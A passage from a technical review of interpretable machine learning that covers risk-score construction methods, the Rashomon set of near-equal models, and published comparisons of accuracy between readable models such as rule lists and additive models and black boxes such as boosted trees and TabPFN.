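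A monotonicity constraint cannot improve the fit to the training data, but it can improve predictions for new patients if it removes a dip that arose by chance in a small group. It does harm when the true relationship changes direction, as with glucose, where forcing the points to rise would hide the danger of low readings. Zhu and colleagues applied the constraint to four of their 15 variables: bilirubin, blood urea, blood pressure and a measure of consciousness. RiskSLIM can impose the same constraints, but Zhu and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it cannot handle scores as large as theirs.

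### AutoScore and boosted scores

AutoScore, a program from 2020, automates the traditional method. It divides each continuous variable into bands, fits a regression to the bands and converts the coefficients into points. On some of Liu and colleagues' data sets, its AUC was so low that they moved its results to an appendix to keep their main charts readable.

Georgantas and Richiardi (2026), in *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores*, apply boosting, the error-correcting method behind boosted-tree models, to risk scores. Each piece of the model is a decision stump, a single yes-or-no question with an amount to add for each answer. The program may use the same question in many rounds. If it adds 0.5 for smoking in one round, 0.4 in another and 0.2 in a third, the final score adds 1.1 for smoking. Because no stump combines two variables, the sum of all the stumps is a table of points that someone can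 add up by hand.

The points are decimals, so these are not quite risk scores in the usual sense. In the published example, which predicts admission to hospital for heart failure, smoking adds 1.1 points, being aged 70 or over adds 1.6, and a weak heartbeat adds 1.9. Multiplying by ten gives whole numbers, though larger ones than most clinical scores use. The unscaled points are easier to interpret, because 1.1 points multiply the rate of admission by e^1.1, or about three.

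Georgantas and Richiardi compared their method with AutoScore over 50 random splits of each data set. On the four classification tasks, their method used an average of 17.0 rules, counting each cut-point as a rule, about 60% fewer than AutoScore's 41.4. The reduction was much smaller, from 34 rules to 29.2, on four tasks that predicted when an event would happen. The table shows the average AUC on the classification tasks, including results for XGBoost, a black box that also uses boosting.

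| Data | AutoScore | Boosted score | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank (future disease) | 0.720 | 0.743 | 0.745 | 0.756 |
| Heart disease | 0.784 | 0.786 | 0.782 | 0.801 |
| Diabetes | 0.801 | 0.817 | 0.825 | 0.820 |
| Home-equity loans | 0.764 | 0.776 | 0.789 | 0.801 |

The boosted scores beat AutoScore on all four, by between 0.002 and 0.023. Georgantas and Richiardi report all four differences as statistically significant, but the 50 splits reuse the same cases, so the tests probably overstate the certainty. Ordinary logistic regression did slightly better than the boosted scores on three of the four. Boosting's main benefit here is therefore a shorter table, and the results do not show that a score can outperform the regression it replaces.

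They did not test RiskSLIM or FasterRisk, so we cannot tell from their results which of the newer methods is best. They said they excluded RiskSLIM because it needs extensive parameter tuning, but Ustun and Rudin say one of its main advantages is that it needs none. Ustun and Rudin seem to be right, at least for users who know how many items they want.

### Which method to use

Rounding is good enough for a first draft, or when the score only has to rank people, if the developer tries several multipliers and estimates the risk at each total from data. RiskSLIM is better for a small score built from a few dozen conditions, especially one that must meet strict requirements. If RiskSLIM proves that no allowed score fits the training data better, and the score still predicts badly, the developer knows that the cause is the requirements or the available conditions. SLIM serves the same purpose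 when users need only a yes or a no.

FasterRisk suits larger or more correlated data, and people who want to compare several versions of a score. GroupFasterRisk is preferable when most inputs are measurements with several cut-points, as in intensive care. Boosted scores can also predict numerical outcomes and the time until an event, which RiskSLIM and FasterRisk were not designed to do. Except for boosting, these methods either need someone to prepare the conditions first or, like AutoScore, divide variables into bands before fitting. Vidal and Ferry mention another exception, a 2024 method by Molero-Río and D'Ambrosio that chooses the cut-points and the score's points together.

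### Signs of a bad score

A reliability diagram plots predicted risk against observed risk for test cases grouped by total score. It makes it easy to see faults that a single calibration figure can hide.

The most worrying fault is a reversal, where people with a higher total have the outcome less often. Suppose 12 of 40 patients with four points fall ill (30%), and 12 of 50 with five points (24%). This could easily be chance, because the six-point difference in percentages has a standard error of about nine points. If the rates were the same with 100 times as many patients, the standard error would be about 0.9 and the reversal would almost certainly be real. In that case, some item probably has too many points or the wrong sign. Ustun and Rudin found reversals in several rounded scores. The doctors who worked with them on the seizure score warned that a reversal could stop colleagues from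 trusting it.

A flat stretch is a milder version of the same problem. If patients with four points fall ill as often as patients with five, the fifth point adds no information about risk. One possible cause is that two items measure nearly the same thing, so the score counts it twice.

A third sign is that a score's predictions leave some ranges of probability unused. The plainly rounded income score never predicted a chance below 20% or above 60%. Yet only 24% of the people in the data had high incomes, and other scores could identify many who almost certainly did not. Rounding had removed all but two of the score's items, which left very few possible totals. Rescaled rounding had the opposite effect on the rearrest data, where its predictions clustered near 0% and 100%.

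Some developers try to repair such scores with Platt scaling, which keeps the points but refits the formula that turns totals into probabilities. This corrects predictions that are too extreme or too high overall. It cannot put reversed totals in the right order or add totals to a score that has too few, so in those cases the developer has to refit the points.

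## Choosing among many nearly equal models

An exact search such as CORELS returns one model, but many others may be almost as good. Researchers call this whole group the Rashomon set. It contains every model of a given kind whose loss is at most a small margin ε above the lowest loss:

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }.

Here F is the set of models considered, such as all rule lists with up to three rules, L(f) is the loss of model f on the training data, and f* is the model in F with the lowest loss. The analyst chooses ε.

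Suppose F contains five lists, which misclassify 300, 304, 309, 318 and 350 of 1,000 people. With ε = 0.01, the limit is 310 mistakes, so the first three lists are in the Rashomon set. The Rashomon ratio, the share of models in F that belong to the set, is 3/5.

The statistician Leo Breiman, one of the inventors of CART, introduced the term "Rashomon effect" in 2001. He took it from the 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four people give different accounts of the same crime. Rudin (2025) recounts in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that Breiman used the term to criticise statisticians who treated a well-fitting model as a description of nature. Two statisticians could fit different models to the same data and reach different conclusions, even though both models passed all the usual checks.

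Breiman also thought that accuracy and simplicity conflict, and he gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. Rudin replies that these grades describe CART's trees, not the best trees available. She also argues that Breiman's observation that many different models can predict about equally well undermines his claim of a conflict, because some of those models are likely to be simple.

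### Why a large set may contain a simple model

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, formalized this intuition in theorems. One theorem assumes that the simple models are a random draw from the complex ones. If 1% of the complex models are good and the draw contains 500 models, the chance that at least one is good is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%. If only 0.01% are good, the chance is 4.9%.

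Real Rashomon sets are a far smaller share of all possible models than that. For decision trees with seven levels of questions, Semenova and colleagues call ratios between one in 10^39 and one in 10^40 large. A random draw would need more than 10^39 simple models to be likely to include a good one, so this theorem cannot explain why simple models do well on real data. The paper itself calls the random draw artificial.

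A second theorem depends on how the simple models are spread out. It has three conditions:

- A small change to a model changes its loss only slightly.
- Every good complex model has a simple model within some fixed distance of it.
- The Rashomon set is large enough to contain everything within that distance of at least one good model.

The set contains every model in the neighbourhood of that good model, including a simple one. If the set contains several such neighbourhoods that do not overlap, each contains a different simple model.

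The argument fails if the simple models are bunched together far from the good ones. It can also fail if a small change in the model can make the loss jump, because a simple model could then be very close to a good one and still predict badly. The error rate can jump this way, since a tiny change in a score may flip a prediction from yes to no, but the logistic loss used for risk scores changes gradually.

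The second condition is easier to meet with few variables. If a risk depends on one variable and ranges from m to M, a model with N flat steps can come within (M − m)/(2N) of it. In the earlier example of a risk that rises from 2% to 10% with age, four steps gave a largest error of one percentage point, which matches this formula. With d variables and N flat pieces, the general error bound shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/d). Halving the error may take 2^d times as many pieces, or 1,024 times for ten variables. A simple model may not come close to the true risk if that risk depends on an intricate combination of many variables.

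Analysts can rarely check all these conditions, so Semenova and colleagues suggest treating similar performance by very different methods as an indirect sign of a large set. They ran five methods, from logistic regression to boosted trees, on 38 public data sets. Wherever the Rashomon ratio was large, the methods' training results were within about five percentage points of each other, and their test results were similar too. But the methods also performed similarly on some data sets with small ratios, so similar performance doesn't prove that the set is large. Five points is also a wide margin, equal to 50 extra mistakes per 1,000 people.

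### How noise favours simple models

Whether someone is rearrested depends partly on chance events, such as whether they find a job. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that this kind of randomness helps explain why large Rashomon sets are common. The argument has four steps:

1. Random outcomes make a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample.
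2. Training results therefore become a worse guide to new cases.
3. Analysts notice this in cross-validation and switch to a simpler kind of model.
4. Among the simpler models, a larger share is nearly as good as the best one.

Suppose someone flips each yes-or-no outcome with a probability of 20%. A model that was wrong in 10% of cases is now wrong in 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%. The variance of its error on a single case, e(1 − e), rises from 0.09 to 0.19. A second model that was wrong in 15% of cases is now wrong in 29%. The gap shrinks from five points to three, so the second model now falls within a four-point margin of the first.

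Noise can make a simple model the better choice even when a complicated process produced the data, because a complex model would also fit the noise (*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, 2024).

Only some of the steps have proofs:

| Step | Proved | Observed on data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random flips increase the variance of the loss | |
| 2 | An upper limit on the gap between training and true error, which loosens as the variance rises | The gap grew with noise for CART trees on four data sets |
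| 3 | | Cross-validation chose shallower trees as noise increased |
| 4 | The share of good trees is larger at smaller depths, under two assumptions | The share fell as trees or linear models grew, across 19 data sets |

A looser upper limit in step 2 does not prove that the gap itself grows. The proof in step 4 assumes that every leaf of a good tree classifies clearly more cases correctly than incorrectly, and that some conditions are too uninformative to produce a good tree by themselves. The share of good trees rises at smaller depths because there are far fewer bad trees, even though the number of good trees may also fall. "Good" here means close to the best model of the same kind, so even a poor kind of model can have a large share of good members. Only the cross-validation in step 3 shows that the simpler models still predict well.

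In a separate experiment, Semenova and colleagues flipped up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 data sets, and the number of near-best trees rose on average. They also proved a direct link between noise and the Rashomon ratio for ridge regression, a linear model that penalises large coefficients, but in that proof the noise was in the inputs, not the outcomes. They acknowledge that the evidence for the overall link is mostly experimental.

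The argument does not apply to problems with little noise, such as recognizing a chair in a photograph, and Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks perform best on such tasks. Rudin's example of a noisy problem is predicting fires and explosions in New York manholes from dispatchers' notes and cable records that go back to the 1880s. Boosting and other complex methods did no better than logistic regression, and power engineers who could understand the regression model helped find mistakes in the data.

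### Computing the set

*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) introduced TreeFARMS, the first program to find every near-best sparse decision tree. It uses GOSDT to find the lowest possible score and sets a threshold, say 5% above that score. It then searches again, discarding a partial tree only if no completed version of it could meet the threshold.

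This second search has to keep candidates that a search for one best model can discard. In the CORELS example, the best R so far was 0.35, and the program discarded another first rule because no list starting with it could have an R below 0.35. A program looking for every list with an R of up to 0.36 would have to keep that rule.

On the Broward data, with a penalty of 0.005 per leaf and a margin of 15%, the set of nearly equal trees contains about 10^12 trees. TreeFARMS saves memory by storing each shared subtree once. For example, if a question has 1,000 acceptable subtrees on each side, 2,000 stored subtrees can represent up to a million trees. TreeFARMS can also draw trees at random from a set too large to store.

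Ordinary sampling methods miss most of the near-best trees. On a small test problem, TreeFARMS found about 10^8 near-best trees in 46 seconds, while a Bayesian sampler found 488 different trees in the same time, not all of them near-best. However, the number of trees overstates their variety, because trees that use the same splits in a different order can make identical predictions.

Mata, Kanamori and Arimura (2022) adapted CORELS in a similar way in *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists*. On the Broward data, their program listed 23,354 rule lists in about 18 minutes, while an earlier method found 40 in 100 minutes. Each list had at most two rules, built from a set of 64 conditions, plus a default. Many of the 23,354 are not good models, because the widest margin, 15 percentage points, allowed lists that did worse than predicting no rearrest for everyone.

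For rule sets, whose rules have no order, *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024) covers both listing every near-best set and drawing a nearly uniform random sample of them. FasterRisk returns a pool of good risk scores but not all of them, so a doctor who finds no suitable score in the pool can't conclude that none exists.

### Using the set to pick a model

With a complete set, an analyst can filter out unsuitable models. Suppose a hospital wants to avoid an expensive blood test. If some trees in the set do not use the test, the hospital can choose one of them and lose no more than the margin on the training data. If every tree in the set uses it, this proves, at least for the conditions supplied, that any tree of the same kind without the test falls outside the margin. A failed attempt to fit a good tree without the test would not prove that.

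The set also shows whether a variable matters in general or only to one model. Xin and colleagues calculated how much each near-best tree relied on each variable. In every near-best tree that predicted who would accept a coupon for a bar, the most important variable was how often the person went to bars. On the Broward data, prior offences were very important to some of the near-best trees.

An analyst can also change the measure used to choose a model. On one data set, the tree that scored best on the original measure gave everyone the same prediction. A tree with six leaves did best on balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the error rates for the two outcomes.

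Fairness conditions work in the same way, but meeting them may require a wider margin. Mata and colleagues measured the difference between racial groups in the share of people predicted to be rearrested. The smallest difference was about 10 points among lists within one percentage point of the best, and about 2 among lists within seven. The measure has a weakness, because a list that predicts no one will be rearrested is useless but has no difference between groups.

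A doctor can similarly reject models that contradict medical knowledge, such as a score in which a known danger sign lowers the predicted risk. Anyone making such choices should do so before looking at the test results, because otherwise the chosen model may look good on the test data partly by luck.

### When good models disagree about a person

The two breast-cancer scores from Liu and colleagues that differ in only one item rank patients almost equally well, but they can disagree about a particular patient. Suppose a 65-year-old woman has an oval lesion and none of the other listed features. The first score subtracts two points for the oval shape and adds three for being 60 or over, which gives her one point and a 42.4% risk of cancer. The second ignores the shape and adds one point for being 45 or over and three for being 60 or over, which gives her four points and a 57.9% risk. With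 a cut-off of 50%, only the second score would classify her as having cancer.

Mata and colleagues compared the best rule list for the Broward data with every list whose error was at most one percentage point higher. For 29% of people, at least one of these lists gave a different prediction from the best list. One list alone did so for 11%.

When two yes-or-no predictions differ, exactly one is right. If the second list is one point less accurate than the best list and gives a different prediction for 11 people in 100, the best list is correct for six of them and the second for five. The study's 721 held-out cases are too few to show reliably which list is more accurate, because the difference in accuracy would have a standard error of about 1.2 points.

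With a wider margin, lists can have almost nothing in common. Mata and colleagues show two that are right in 62.5% and 60.9% of cases but disagree about 32.5% of people:

| | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1: predict rearrest | Any juvenile felonies, and the current charge is a felony | Male with any juvenile crimes |
| Rule 2: predict rearrest | No juvenile misdemeanours, and more than three prior offences | Aged 18 to 20 with no prior offences |
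| Default | No rearrest | No rearrest |

The first list predicts rearrest for a 40-year-old man with five prior offences but not for a 19-year-old man with none, if neither has a juvenile record. The second list does the reverse. Each man could read the rule that counted against him, but he would not learn from it that a similarly accurate list would have predicted no rearrest for him.

These rates come from one data set and very short lists, so they may not hold elsewhere. Choosing among nearly equal models is also a problem for black boxes, since many of them can be about equally accurate. But in Semenova and colleagues' experiments with flipped outcomes, near-best trees on most of the data sets disagreed more as noise increased. This complicates the case for simple models, because the noise that makes a good one more likely to exist can also make the choice among them more arbitrary.

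### Unstable rules and possible remedies

Large Rashomon sets also help explain why learned rules change when the data change slightly, as the age bands in the ten Broward lists did. If thousands of models are nearly tied, changing a few cases can make a different one the best. Xin and colleagues removed 1% of the cases from a data set in two different ways. Most of the good trees remained good, but the best tree could change.

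They also proved that if an analyst removes k of n cases, a margin of 2k/(nS) above the original best score S is wide enough to include the new best tree, with the margin expressed as a fraction of S. If S is 0.30 and the analyst removes 1% of the cases, the margin is 0.02/0.30, or about 7% above the best score. An analyst who has already computed a set that wide can find the new best tree in it without another search.

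One remedy is to choose a more typical model. Mata and colleagues found lists whose largest disagreement with any other good list was smaller than the best list's. Using one of these would make the prediction depend less on which list was chosen, and would lower training accuracy by at most one percentage point.

Another approach, used by the 2021 method SIRUS, is to extract rules from a forest of many trees and keep only those that appear often. Krishnamoorthy (2026) objects in *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* that the remaining rules still overlap, and that with methods of this kind 20 or more rules can apply to one person, sometimes supporting opposite predictions. The rules may be more stable, but the prediction is harder to follow than one from a rule list.

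Organisations could also use several near-equal models to find doubtful cases. Babbar and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kobylińska and colleagues in which comparing predictions from varied good models led to more robust decisions. They also cite 2026 work by Hsu and colleagues showing that Rashomon sets contain models that do well on fairness, robustness and privacy. A court could have a person look more closely at every case on which good models disagree. At the rate Mata and colleagues measured, that would be 29% of cases, even with a margin of one percentage point.

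## Measuring what transparency costs in accuracy

An organisation that prefers a readable model will want to know how many more mistakes that model makes than the best black-box model. Published estimates of the difference in accuracy range from zero to more than ten percentage points. Much of that range comes from how researchers set up their comparisons and which readable models they tried.

### How to compare models fairly

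A readable model and an opaque one should be compared on the same cases and variables. In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues predicted house prices and found that ZIP codes dominated their early models. They removed ZIP codes from the data for every model, partly because ZIP codes correlate strongly with race in the United States. If they had removed them only from the readable models, they would have attributed the accuracy lost by removing ZIP codes to transparency.

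The settings of both models, such as the maximum depth of a tree, also need to be chosen with equal care. Rudin notes that changing a method's settings can affect its accuracy more than switching to another method. For example, IGANN's developers found that their additive model, made from small neural networks, could beat the explainable boosting machine. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) mostly found the reverse, and attributes the difference to a setting in the earlier study that stopped the boosting machine from combining variables.

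Researchers have an incentive to make such choices. Rudin complains that journals and conferences often reject papers that show little or no gain, which encourages researchers to tune their own method more than its rivals and to leave out data sets with unfavorable results. Researchers who develop readable models have the same incentive.

Tuning can also inflate measured accuracy. Suppose a researcher tries 50 settings that would all be 80% accurate on new cases, and tests each on the same 200 cases. Each result has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, so if the results were independent, the best would be about 86%. Sharing the test cases makes the results dependent and the inflation smaller, but the inflation still favours whichever method has more settings to try.

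Nested cross-validation avoids this by splitting the data twice. The researcher sets one part aside for testing, runs cross-validation on the rest to choose the settings, and tests only the chosen version on the part set aside. The researcher repeats the whole procedure until each part has served as the test data.

The difference in accuracy between two models needs its own margin of error. Suppose a black box and a rule list classify the same 2,000 people and disagree on 100 of them. The black box is correct on 60 of those and the rule list on the other 40, so the black box is one percentage point more accurate overall. The standard error of that difference is about half a point. If both models were roughly 80% accurate, an analyst who treated the results as coming from two separate groups of people would calculate a standard error of about 1.3 points, and might wrongly dismiss the difference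 as noise.

A good report also gives each model's size, because a "decision tree" can have four leaves or 250. It should include calibration as well as AUC, with both models recalibrated in the same way. Otherwise a risk score may look poorly calibrated only because nobody refitted the table that converts its totals into risks.

### The claim that accuracy need not suffer

Rudin writes that when data are structured and have meaningful features, complex classifiers such as boosted trees and neural networks often do not perform significantly better than logistic regression or rule lists after preprocessing. Meaningful features are ones like age or number of past strokes, not single pixels. Rudin and colleagues later went further, writing that no scientific evidence shows a general tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability when one considers the whole project, from raw data to conclusions,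 and not only model fitting.

Rudin disputes the common assumption that models lose accuracy as they become easier to explain. A chart from DARPA, the American defence research agency, illustrates the assumption with a smooth curve, but its axes have no numbers and the curve is not based on data. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box to predict loan defaults and then explain it. According to Rudin, black boxes had no advantage on those data, and an additive model by Rudin's own team won one of the prizes.

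Researchers usually fix the data and the measure of success before they test algorithms. In a real project, analysts look at the model, notice something odd, correct the data and refit the model. A readable model makes oddities easier to notice, so it may lead to better data and end up more accurate.

Rudin's main evidence is the project on New York's electricity grid, which included the manhole predictions. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team improved performance significantly by interpreting the results and reprocessing the data, and in doing so found false assumptions about how the records were created. The most accurate models it found were sparse and used variables developed over several rounds.

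This is a good reason to fit a readable model early in a project, but a weaker reason to use one at the end, because analysts can also train a black box on the repaired data. Few would bother if the gap were 1%, but if it were five points, they might use the readable model to clean the data and then deploy the black box. Nobody ran a second New York project with black boxes and diagnostic tools for comparison, and Rudin does not quantify the improvement in her account.

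Rudin does accept using black boxes to gauge what accuracy is possible. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) similarly recommends starting with a linear model or a tree, moving on to additive models and then to more complex ones, and measuring the gain at each step. It also cites the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often reach over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones.

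The percentage of a black box's error reduction that a simple model achieves can make the simple model sound better than it is. Suppose always predicting the more common outcome is wrong in 30% of cases, a black box in 10% and a simple model in 12%. The simple model achieves 90% of the black box's error reduction but makes 20% more mistakes than the black box.

### Three gaps that are easy to confuse

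Debates about the cost of transparency often mix up three comparisons:

- an additive model against a black box
- a short rule list or risk score against an additive model
- an optimised list or tree against a greedy one

Researchers count additive models as interpretable, so an additive model that matches boosted trees is an encouraging result for interpretable models in general, but a three-rule list might still be much less accurate. A poor result for CART may reflect its greedy search more than any limit on how accurate small trees can be.

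### Additive models against black boxes

For a yes-or-no outcome, an additive model has the form

log-odds = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d),

where b is a constant, each x is one variable and each f is a curve that turns its value into an amount to add. In a logistic regression with the raw measurements as inputs, every curve is a straight line. In a risk score, every curve is a staircase whose steps are whole numbers of points.

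The explainable boosting machine learns its curves from many small trees. It fits a tree that uses only age, then one that uses only blood pressure to correct some of the remaining errors, and cycles through all the variables many times. Adding up all the age trees gives the curve for age. A reader can inspect every curve, but adding up 30 of them by hand would be tedious.

Purely additive models fail when the effect of one variable reverses depending on another. Suppose two medicines each cure a disease but cancel each other out. Half of all patients take the first. Half of those who take it, and half of those who don't, take the second. The additive model's best-fitting curves are flat, so it gives everyone a 50% chance of recovery. A rule list gets every case right: if the patient takes both, predict no recovery; otherwise, if the patient takes the first, predict recovery; otherwise, if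 the patient takes the second, predict recovery; otherwise, predict no recovery.

The boosting machine can handle this case because it can add terms for pairs of variables. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models still lose accuracy when interactions among many variables dominate, but that they remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small data sets. As a rule of thumb, Rudin and colleagues suggest additive models for continuous measurements with at most pairwise interactions, and rule lists or trees for categorical variables that interact in more complicated ways.

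Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on twenty tabular data sets. They tuned the models extensively with cross-validation, in 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability. This is valuable support from outside Rudin's group, though one of the researchers, Mathias Kraus, also helped develop IGANN. The conclusion is also modest, because it rules out a black box that always performs better but not a small average loss in performance from choosing an interpretable model.

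Bell and colleagues, at New York University, show that the measured loss from using a transparent model depends heavily on the measure chosen. They predicted which of 1,044 Portuguese students would fail their final year and which of 21,613 houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000. They assumed that a school could tutor only a quarter of its students and tax assessors could visit only a quarter of the houses. So besides accuracy, they measured precision in the top quarter, the share of the highest-scoring 25% of cases that were actually positive.

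| Data and model | Accuracy | Precision in the top quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Students: boosted trees | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Students: logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Students: decision tree | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Houses: boosted trees | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Houses: logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Houses: decision tree | 0.86 | 0.78 |

Logistic regression is almost as accurate as boosted trees on both problems. But if assessors use the models to choose 250 of 1,000 houses to visit, about 212 of the houses will be expensive with boosted trees and about 188 with logistic regression. If a school tutors the quarter of students ranked most likely to fail, about 192 of the 250 places go to students who were going to fail when it uses either of these models, compared with 145 when it uses the decision tree.

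The student result may be too favourable to the transparent models. The records of absences and past failures included the year the models were meant to predict, and nobody could separate out that year's data. Bell and colleagues consider this harmless because it helped every model. But it could have narrowed the gap in accuracy, since most models do well on an easy problem.

### Short lists and scores against larger models

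The risk scores from Zhao and Welsch and from Georgantas and Richiardi trailed larger models by at most 0.025 in AUC, but both pairs of researchers were testing their own methods.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, at the University of Essex, report much larger gaps. They tested rule learners, other readable models and black boxes on thirty public data sets with up to 19,000 cases, using five-fold cross-validation. Size in the table below means the average number of rules or tree leaves.

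| Model | Type | Average accuracy | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SamRuLe | Rule list | 70.5% | 15 |
| FERL, compact | Fuzzy rules | 77.8% | 6 |
| NeuRules | Rule list | 79.3% | 19 |
| CART | Greedy tree | 79.8% | 175 |
| FIGS | Sum of small trees | 80.6% | 28 |
| Logistic regression | Additive | 81.1% | |
| FERL, deep | Fuzzy rules | 83.2% | 143 |
| Neural network | Black box | 84.7% | |
| Boosted trees | Black box | 85.6% | |
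| Random forest | Black box | 86.6% | |

The random forest, which combines the votes of many trees, was on average 3.4 points more accurate than the best rule learner, 7.3 points more accurate than NeuRules and 16 points more accurate than SamRuLe. These results are hard to reconcile with a broad claim that there is no trade-off between transparency and accuracy.

The best rule learner, FERL, is the researchers' own method. Its deep version is long, averaging 143 rules, and uses fuzzy conditions, which can be partly true. A person might meet "high blood pressure" to a degree of 0.6, match several rules in part and receive a prediction from a formula that combines them. The compact version has only six rules, but it scores nearly nine points below the random forest.

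The test also puts short lists at a disadvantage because some of the data sets have many classes, and a list with three rules and a default can predict at most four of them. The gaps would probably be smaller for yes-or-no outcomes such as rearrest or stroke. The data were also fixed, so nobody could inspect a model and then repair the data, a process from which Rudin expects readable models to gain.

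Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also tested how well the models' confidence predicted their mistakes. They measured each model's error rate on its most confident cases, then on progressively larger shares of the cases, and averaged these rates. The average was 6.3% for the random forest, 9.2% for the deep version of FERL, 10.6% for logistic regression, 14.1% for NeuRules and 19.9% for CART. An organisation that wants to pass doubtful cases to a person would therefore lose more by using NeuRules or CART than their accuracy suggests.

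Billa and colleagues, at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia, ran a larger test but included only interpretable methods. They used 216 real data sets from a public collection, 137 for predicting a quantity, such as a price, and 79 for predicting one of two classes. They tested sixteen methods, nine for quantities and seven for classes, with four kinds of model counted in both groups. They chose settings on one part of the data and tested on another, but did not use full nested cross-validation because it would have taken too long. They also kept the models fairly small, for example by limiting ordinary decision trees to six levels of questions.

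The researchers found a clear ranking among models that predict quantities. The explainable boosting machine ranked first. Next came symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, along with IGANN and a polynomial model. Decision trees and plain linear models were in the bottom group. The top three still ranked highest when the researchers tested them on a range of outcomes missing from the training data.

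The methods could hardly be ranked by how well they predicted classes. The boosting machine had a slight lead, and naive Bayes, an old method that treats the variables as unrelated within each class, did badly. Logistic regression, trees and the rest overlapped too much to rank. Billa and colleagues also tried to use features of the data, such as size and noise, to predict which of two methods would do better. This worked when the methods were predicting quantities but failed when they were predicting classes.

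One likely reason is that a classifier only has to put each case on the correct side of a boundary, whereas a model that predicts prices has to get the amount right everywhere. A tree with eight leaves can predict only eight different prices, but eight groups may be enough for a yes-or-no decision. For the decisions that rule lists usually serve, a small tree may be only slightly less accurate than an additive model, but the analyst has to try several kinds of model to find out. Because the study included no black boxes, it cannot show how far these models were from the best possible accuracy.

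In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) examined which step in simplifying a model reduces its accuracy. They fitted one equation to each of four financial data sets, dropped the least important variables, and then replaced each remaining measurement with a yes-or-no condition worth 1 to 5 points. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of alarms that are correct as the model raises more of them. Random guessing gets a score about equal to the share of cases that are positive.

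| Data | Positive cases | All variables | Fewer variables | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default | 10.1% | 0.886 | 0.885 | 0.329 |
| Account fraud | 9.4% | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.333 |
| Credit-card default | 22.1% | 0.380 | 0.377 | 0.303 |
| Card fraud | 0.17% | 0.677 | 0.675 | 0.018 |

Dropping variables reduced accuracy by almost nothing, even on the loan data, where about seven of 42 remained. Turning the measurements into conditions reduced it greatly. But Lumadjeng and colleagues deliberately split nearly every variable at its median instead of searching for good cut-points, so the table shows the accuracy lost to crude splits.

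The card-fraud data show why median cuts fail for rare events. The score kept about three variables, each cut at its median, so half of all transactions meet each condition. If the conditions are unrelated, one transaction in eight meets all three. Even if that group contained every fraud, only about 1.4% of its transactions would be fraudulent. A useful score would need cut-points far out in the tail of each variable's distribution.

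In some of the datasets, the exact weights mattered less than the measurements. On credit-card default, giving every condition one point worked better than weighting the points (0.334 against 0.303). After Lumadjeng and colleagues recalibrated every version, the average calibration error never exceeded 0.016. The card-fraud score was almost perfectly calibrated because it gave nearly every transaction a tiny risk, which also made it almost useless.

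### Optimised rules against greedy ones

Billa and colleagues also compared ordinary greedy trees with those from GOSDT, the program that searches for provably optimal trees. The greedy trees predicted only slightly better, and GOSDT's were much smaller.

A provably optimal tree can be less accurate than a greedy one on new cases because its certificate of optimality covers only the training data. GOSDT also works with yes-or-no conditions, whereas a greedy tree can split a measurement at any value. As on the Broward data, exact search did not improve accuracy here. Its main benefits were a shorter model and the certificate.

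The Essex results include both SamRuLe and CART, but they can't settle this question. CART had 175 leaves on average and SamRuLe had 15 rules, so the nine-point difference between them combines the effects of search and size. A fair test would limit both to the same number of rules.

Exact search also takes longer. In Billa and colleagues' test, GOSDT took about 100 times as long as greedy trees, and IGANN was the only slower classifier. More flexible models such as the explainable boosting machine took 10 to 100 times as long as simple ones. Billa and colleagues call the extra time for sparse models an "interpretability tax". An extra hour of computing hardly matters for a score that a hospital fits once and uses for years, but it could matter for a fraud model that a bank retrains every night.

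### Stronger black boxes

Forests and boosted trees were for years the most accurate black-box models for tabular data, and most of these comparisons use them as the standard. Tabular foundation models have raised that standard. Noah Hollmann, Samuel Müller and colleagues introduced the best-known one, TabPFN, in 2022. It is a neural network trained in advance on a huge number of artificial tables. An analyst gives it a real table of past cases with known outcomes, along with the new cases, and it returns predictions without further training.

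TabPFN's developers reported in 2025 that its second version beat tuned boosted trees by a wide margin on tables of up to 10,000 rows. Many medical and criminal-justice data sets are that small, including the Broward data. Neither Bell and colleagues nor Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tested a model of this kind, so their results may understate how much accuracy a readable model now gives up. Rudin's statement that methods perform similarly on structured data also predates TabPFN, and studies that compared readable models only with older black boxes can't show that her statement still holds.

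The gain is limited, however, because no algorithm can predict the part of an outcome that depends on chance. A foundation model is therefore most useful as a quick test of how much accuracy a readable model gives up. It needs little or no tuning, which removes one source of unfairness in the comparison. If it does no better than a ten-item score on the same variables, the analyst has good reason to think that a more complex model would add little.

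Foundation models may also help improve readable models. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using foundation models to choose which variables an additive model should combine.

### What a small difference in AUC means

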